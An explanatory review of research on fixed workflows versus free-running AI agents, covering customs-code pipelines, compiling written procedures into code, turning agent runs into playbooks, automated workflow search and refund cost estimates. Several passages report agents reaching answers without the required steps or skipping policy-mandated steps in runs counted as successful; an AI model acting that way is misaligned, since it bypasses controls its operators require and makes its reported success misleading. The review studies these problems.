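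Fixed workflows could plausibly make results more repeatable, but this is poorly tested. Even when the steps are fixed, the text that the model writes in each one can vary. In Dan and colleagues' study, 65 percent of the variation in success remained after they accounted for the task, the model and the harness. Some of that is luck in individual runs, so even very capable agents may not succeed on the same tasks every time. It is still unclear whether a pipeline would reduce this variation, because Li and colleagues' three runs are not enough to tell.

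### A fixed pipeline for customs codes

Customs classification suits fixed steps better than software repair does, because its rules prescribe an order. Every traded product needs a code from the Harmonized System, an international list used to determine import duties. The code's first four digits give the product's heading, and the next two give its subheading. When several headings fit, legal notes determine which one applies.

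Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, built a six-stage pipeline for the Chinese tariff. The model first extracts a product's material, form and use from its description. Software retrieves about 40 possible headings, and the model cuts them to about ten by reading the headings alone. It then reads the legal notes and keeps three, chooses a subheading, and gives its three best codes with quotations from the relevant rules. The model can reconsider a candidate within a stage, but it can't change the order of the stages.

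One test product was a self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model asked directly often files it under "other articles of plastics". The pipeline loads the notes for the plastics chapter and finds that the more specific heading for self-adhesive plastic film takes priority.

The pipeline's first choice matched the first four digits of the official answer for 75.0 percent of 632 products, and the first six digits for 64.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a free agent on the same data, so we can't conclude from these figures that fixed stages are more accurate. They cite the best agent in the benchmark's original paper, which scored 46.8 percent, but that agent had to get all ten digits of the American code right, which is harder than getting six.

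The answers in the benchmark are also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues had a language model, and then a customs expert, review the 226 products where the pipeline disagreed with the official code. The reviewers judged that the rules supported the pipeline in 96 cases and the official code in 34, that experts could reasonably disagree in 83, and that the remaining 13 had faulty data. The screen film from the pipeline's own demonstration is one of the 96, so the benchmark scored that answer as wrong.

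The paper says that crediting the 96 cases and the 13 faulty ones would raise the accuracy to about 85.8 percent, but its counts give 81.5 percent (515 of 632). The review also could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the products on which the pipeline and the official code agreed.

The fixed stages were more clearly useful for finding errors. The pipeline chose the wrong four-digit heading for 158 products, and the researchers could trace each error to a stage. In 35 cases the search never retrieved the right heading. In 102 cases the model kept the right heading until the stage that applies the legal notes, then ranked another above it, so the team knows to work on how the model applies the notes rather than on the search. A customs officer can also follow the record of these stages, though a quoted rule doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

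### When a new model breaks the old workflow

Zhang and colleagues also ran the pipeline with a smaller open-weight model, which gave the same six-digit code as the larger one for 77.4 percent of products. They take this as evidence that the workflow doesn't depend on one particular model. But they don't report the smaller model's accuracy, which could be anywhere from about 42 to 87 percent given that level of agreement. Changing the model also changed the code for 143 products, even though every stage stayed the same. The two versions wouldn't be interchangeable for an importer if the different codes led to different duties.

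Production teams have met a similar problem when upgrading. Pan and colleagues report that prompts, scaffolds and tests become tied to a particular model's behaviour, and that a newer model can break a working system. One team therefore keeps older models running alongside newer ones. This is only a temporary solution for teams that rent their models, since the provider can withdraw them.

Several interviewed teams avoid fine-tuning for the same reason. Fine-tuning ties the system to one model version, and a team must repeat the training when it changes versions. Fourteen of the 20 teams use models without fine-tuning.

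Pan and colleagues don't compare fixed workflows with free agents on this point, and the published tests suggest that both can do worse after a model change. The newer Claude models that did worse than older ones on Amazon's business procedures ran in a free loop. In Zhao and colleagues' test, replacing GLM-4.7-Flash with Qwen3-Coder-Next cut SWE-agent's score from 51 tasks to 22 but raised Agentless's from 23 to 39. A team can't assume that a model with better general scores will do better in its own system.

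A fixed workflow makes a model upgrade easier to check if the team has saved the input and output of each stage. The team can run the new model on one stage at a time and see where the answers change. It can also remove a stage and rerun the saved cases to test whether that stage is still worth keeping, as Li and colleagues did when they found that function summaries no longer helped. Steps that exist for legal or financial reasons should stay regardless of the result.

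## Who writes the procedure, and can it be taken from an agent's own runs?

A person still has to supply the rules of a procedure, such as the 200-dollar limit on refunds, but software can do much of the work of turning those rules into a workflow. A model can translate a written procedure into code. Software can also extract a workflow from an agent's successful runs, or try many workflows and keep the one that scores best. The last two methods are riskier, because a good result doesn't show which steps the company requires.

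### What staff know and the text leaves out

The patient-registration procedure that Nandi and colleagues reproduce requires staff to verify insurance twice but doesn't include instructions for doing so. One step calls for verification three to seven days before the appointment and allows a repeat on the day. A later step requires verification before check-in. A receptionist would probably guess that the second check is meant to catch insurance that has lapsed since the first. An agent would need to know which system to query, what reply counts as verified, and what to do if the insurance has lapsed.

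A longer text doesn't necessarily solve this. Nandi and colleagues compared the three-page procedure with a seven-page one from another health network. GPT-4 Turbo rated the longer one less ambiguous but more dependent on knowledge missing from the text, and human reviewers checked its ratings.

Instructions written for agents have similar gaps. *Synapse* (2026), which repairs such instructions much as software tools repair code, notes that a condition in one sentence may apply to an action in another. The same value may also appear under different names.

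Schabert and Peters measured how much wording matters by giving DeepSeek V3.2 several versions of the same business procedures. The figures are averages over 12 procedures, so they differ slightly from the pooled results given earlier.

| Version of the procedure | Correct answers | Correct, with the steps followed | Shortcuts, as a share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.3% |
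| Plain text and a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% | 0.4% |
| Formal wording | 82.6% | 78.4% | 5.1% |
| Formal wording, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% | 0.2% |

The formal wording comes from the main experiment. In early trials, adding words like MUST made almost no difference alone. The rewriting that worked also specified the exact tool and inputs for each step, the thresholds for each decision, and what to do in unusual cases. Someone had to know or find out these details before writing them down.

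About 4 of the 22 points gained came from answers the model gave without following the steps. A precise text seems to make it easier to work out the answer without calling the tools. Four of the formal procedures also include corrections from the pilot runs described earlier, so the rewriting may suit the test cases unusually well. Even so, the wording mattered far more for this model than whether it received the whole text at once or one step at a time.

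### Translating a written procedure into code

Giroh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Structuring the Unstructured*, describe SYNTACT, an Amazon system that turns a written SOP into a workflow program. It works in three stages:

1. The clarifier looks for gaps. A model lists questions about the text ten times over, and software merges the duplicates and drops the irrelevant ones. The system looks for answers in the company's documents. If it finds none, a model makes an assumption or passes the question to a person.
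2. The planner matches each task to an existing tool, flags tasks that need a new one, and lists the inputs. It then drafts the procedure in Python, has a model check the draft against the original text, and converts it to a simple structured outline.
3. The implementor goes through the outline line by line. It turns each line into a tool call, a piece of code or a model call, and keeps a record of every variable and its type.

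One example is an SOP for deciding whether a film suits children. The vague version sends a case to a person if its ratings "are high", and the clarifier should ask what rating counts as high. The full version sets the thresholds at 8.5 on one site and 60 percent on the other.

SYNTACT's workflows passed 88.4 percent of test cases. Simpler prompting, with three calls to a Claude model from 2024 or early 2025, passed 6.5 to 20.8 percent. Much of the difficulty was in writing correct code in the company's workflow language, since SYNTACT passed only 48.1 percent without the implementor. Removing the clarifier lowered the pass rate by 8 points, but the drop grew to 14 points (from 76 to 62 percent) when Giroh and colleagues made a quarter of the steps in the documents vague or deleted them.

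These scores rest on only four workflows that people checked from end to end. Performance also fell on procedures longer than about 100 lines, and the system can't read tables or images. The clarifier's assumptions are also a risk. If the shop's text said only that "large refunds need approval", a model might assume a $500 limit, and the resulting program would apply it to every customer.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, start from a more precise document. A person writes a specification that lists the steps, inputs and rules in a set format. Software then chooses a tested code template and ready-made modules, for example for database access, and the model fills in only the business logic, usually 20 to 50 lines. The program must pass four checks before anyone uses it:

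1. A scanner looks for security flaws.
2. Other tools check the syntax and the types of the variables.
3. The program runs on sample inputs in isolation.
4. Software compares its output with known correct answers.

If a check fails, the model uses the error message to rewrite the code. The published pseudocode then goes on to the next check without repeating the one that failed. Rerunning all four checks would be safer, since a rewrite can introduce a new fault anywhere. The security scanner missed 5 of 20 programs that contained deliberate flaws, so passing it doesn't prove that the code is safe.

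On 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its inputs, 384 of the compiled programs gave the right result. The fourth check caught the other 16 before deployment. That check requires the right answers in advance, and it can't catch a fault that affects only cases missing from the test set.

Compilation used about 9,600 tokens, once, and the finished programs made no model calls. Calling the model directly used 552 tokens each time. Trooskens and colleagues report that compilation therefore breaks even at about 17 runs.

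Pure code did badly on a messier task, reading 5,680 scanned invoices. Fixed text patterns extracted 20.3 percent of the key fields correctly, against 80.0 percent for a direct model call. A compiled program that called the model only to read the fields also reached 80.0 percent, and did better than the direct call on line items (80.4 against 74.5 percent). Its median time was 2.7 seconds, less than half the direct call's, but retries raised its mean to 10.3 seconds.

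Their insurance approval example shows why a person should compare the compiled program with the specification. The model reads a patient's chart and extracts facts such as blood sugar and body mass index, and code then decides whether to approve the drug. The specification requires checking that body mass index is between 10 and 100. The published code doesn't do this, even though the decision uses body mass index, though it does check blood sugar, which the decision doesn't use. The extraction function may check body mass index, but a reviewer would want to see that check.

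### Freezing what an agent already does

An agent that has solved the same problem fifty times has left fifty records of how to do it. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system for network faults at Microsoft Azure that turns such records into playbooks, which are reusable workflows for one kind of fault. A playbook can run in three ways, and it moves down this table as evidence accumulates:

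| How the playbook runs | Tokens per run | Needed to move to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses its actions, and people approve any change to the network | 10,000 to 50,000 | 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs, generated tests passed, no recent human override |
| Code fixes the steps, and a model only interprets or classifies | 1,000 to 5,000 | 50 successful runs, at least 99% consistent classification, a rule that covers every input seen, tests passed without the model, human review |
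| Code only | None | |

After a successful run, the software lists the agent's tool calls in order and works out which results led to which branch. It replaces details such as device names with variables and marks the points where a person gave approval. Later, it looks for steps where the model always gives the same classification and replaces them with rules.

Over eight months, the share of incidents that code handled alone rose from zero to about 45 percent. Another 30 percent or so ran as hybrids, and the agent handled the rest. The cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent while the number of incidents doubled. Malik presents these figures as observations from one company, not a controlled comparison. The change in mix could explain the whole saving. If a hybrid run costs a tenth as much as an agent run and a code-only run costs nothing, the average cost falls to 0.25 + 0.30 ×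 0.1 = 0.28 of the original, a saving of 72 percent.

Ten runs are too few to reveal a rare branch reliably. In the earlier example, 50 of the shop's 500 daily refunds were over 200 dollars. The chance that ten refunds picked at random include none of these is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and a playbook taken from such a sample would have no approval step. With fifty runs, the chance of missing every large refund falls to 0.5 percent, but the chance of missing a branch that one customer in a hundred needs is still about 60 percent. Malik acknowledges that the system may promote a playbook too early when it has seen too few cases, and relies on human review and automatic demotion to limit the damage.

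Collecting more runs won't correct the procedure if the agent habitually skips a step. Most of the successful telephone-support runs in Kang and colleagues' study, described earlier, had skipped or misordered something the policy required. Software that learned from those runs would build the same mistakes into the procedure, so the reviewer needs the written policy as well as the records. Malik argues that each move towards code makes a playbook safer because its behaviour becomes easier to reproduce and verify, but this is true only if the behaviour was right.

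Some systems also extract workflows from failed runs by mistake. According to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), one system that extracts written workflows from web agents' runs relies on a model to judge which runs succeeded. On shopping tasks, about half of its new workflows came from runs that had failed. The system rejects duplicates but doesn't remove wrong workflows, so an agent can keep retrieving them. Comparing several attempts at the same task helps somewhat. A workflow drawn from one run can preserve unnecessary or false steps, and in the tests in *WISE-Flow* (2026), workflows drawn from several runs guided agents better.

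### When the agent takes over again

Malik's system returns a playbook to a less rigid form when it fails, violates a safety rule or stops passing its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the code could no longer read it. The system demoted the playbook to a hybrid so a model could interpret the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

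That change was easy to notice because the code broke. An outdated refund limit, like the one in the earlier example, would cause no error, and tests generated from old runs would still pass. The shop could catch this by linking each program to the version of the policy it came from and blocking the program when the policy changes.

El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, are more cautious about what they infer from a record. One call may follow another only because the agent happened to make them in that order. Their system treats a call as dependent on an earlier one only if it uses a value that could have come only from that earlier call. It also compares the inputs of repeated calls. If the inputs vary slightly until one call succeeds, it identifies retries and drops them. It keeps repeated calls that are part of the work, such as a separate search for each song in a list.

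Workflows built from an agent's own runs were tested on two kinds of request in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. For requesting money through a payment app, the workflow needed 11 calls, while the agent had made 34. In a further test, each case was withheld in turn, and a workflow built from the other cases was run on it. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks. The failing case needed a branch that the other runs had never taken, so the workflow escalated it.

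The system declined to build a workflow for the other kind of request, which involved a music app and a to-do list, because the records left unclear the details of an action that couldn't be undone. Requests that match no workflow go to the ordinary agent, which costs more but is no worse than before. A wrong match could run the wrong procedure, and El Yadouni and Li didn't test how often that happens. They also didn't measure the cost of building a workflow, so the drop from 34 calls to 11 may not be a net saving.

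### Searching for a workflow that scores well

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, had a model invent workflows and test them. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to decide which lines of play to explore. Each point on its tree is a complete workflow, written as code that makes one or more model calls. The search runs as follows:

1. Software sets aside a fifth of the problems for the search. It runs a blank workflow on them five times and keeps the problems whose scores vary most.
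2. It picks an existing workflow to improve, usually a good one.
3. A model makes one change, such as adding a step that reviews the answer or rewording an instruction. It can see which earlier changes to that workflow helped and which didn't.
4. Software runs the new workflow five times on the chosen problems and records the average score.
5. The search repeats from step 2 for up to 20 rounds, or stops early if the best scores no longer improve.

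The second step needs some randomness, or the search would keep refining its first decent idea. The probability of picking workflow *i* out of *n* candidates is

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where sᵢ is its score, s_max is the best score so far, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The first term gives every candidate, including the blank workflow, a minimum chance. The second favours high scores.

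Across six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and reading, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 percent with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 72.8 percent for a single call and 76.0 percent for the best hand-designed method, which takes the most common of five answers. Some rounds made the workflow worse. In one, the model added a reviewer that altered answers without further reasoning, and in another it reworded the problems in a way that overemphasized discounts.

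The workflows were also tailored to the model that AFlow used in the search. On a set of coding exercises, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7 percent with the workflow found for it and 90.8 percent with the one found for DeepSeek-V2.5. The second score was slightly below that of the five-answer method. A team that changes models may therefore have to search again. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) puts the cost of one 20-round AFlow search at about 44 dollars.

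Later systems search more broadly. AFlow draws on a list of human-written building blocks, such as "review and revise", and *A²Flow* (2025) replaces that list with blocks it generates. *HierFlow* (2026) divides a task into subtasks and runs a smaller search for the code that handles each one.

The evidence that such searches save money is mixed. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested a related method on four benchmarks. They compared its cost per correct answer, including both design and running costs, with that of simple hand-made agents. The automatic designs became cheaper after about 15,000 questions on two of the benchmarks, and never did on the other two. The automatic designs cost more to run than the hand-made agents, so only a gain in accuracy could repay the search. Showing the designing model all of its previous attempts gave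 worse results than showing it none.

*MetaAgent* (2025) reports that automatically designed state machines matched or beat MetaGPT at a relatively low total cost. But the test had only 11 tasks, and MetaGPT's five roles and long documents make it expensive to run, so it is an easy system to beat on cost.

A search like AFlow's keeps whatever raises the score. Requiring staff to approve large refunds wouldn't make test answers more accurate, so the search wouldn't favor adding that step. Someone would have to make it mandatory in advance and let the search change only the rest of the workflow.

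### How many refunds repay the cost

The 17-run figure for Compiled AI compares a program with a single model call and leaves out people's time. A fuller estimate for the shop needs a few assumptions:

- An agent with the whole procedure in its instructions costs 2.1 cents per refund, which is what Kimi K2.5 cost per case in Schabert and Peters's experiment.
- The compiled script makes two short model calls, with 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output in total. At the same model's prices, that costs 0.12 cents.
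- The script can't handle 5 percent of cases, and the agent then takes them at the full 2.1 cents.
- Compiling uses 9,600 tokens. At the highest price that Trooskens and colleagues use, 75 dollars per million tokens, that is 72 cents.
- Staff spend eight hours, at 60 dollars an hour, settling unclear rules, writing test cases and reviewing the code.

If C is the cost of compiling, *a* the cost of an agent run, *b* the cost of a script run and *f* the share of cases that go back to the agent, the number of runs needed is

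n = C / (a − b − f × a)

Each refund saves 2.1 − 0.12 − 0.105 = 1.875 cents. The savings would cover the token cost alone after 39 refunds. With staff time included, the cost is about 481 dollars, which takes roughly 25,600 refunds to recover, or 51 days at 500 refunds a day. If the shop used a model ten times as expensive for everything except the compiling, it would recover the cost after only about 2,600 refunds.

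Rule changes affect the result more than token prices do. Suppose the shop revises its policy once a month, and updating and testing the script takes four hours, or 240 dollars. The script saves about 281 dollars a month, so the net saving would be about 41 dollars a month, and recovering the original cost would take almost a year.

Some of those hours would be needed even without compiling. An agent that follows the procedure as text also needs exact thresholds and tool names, as DeepSeek's 22-point gain showed, and someone has to keep them up to date. One 340-dollar refund paid to the wrong person would cancel the savings from about 18,000 runs, so at these prices the shop should choose mainly by which system makes fewer costly errors.
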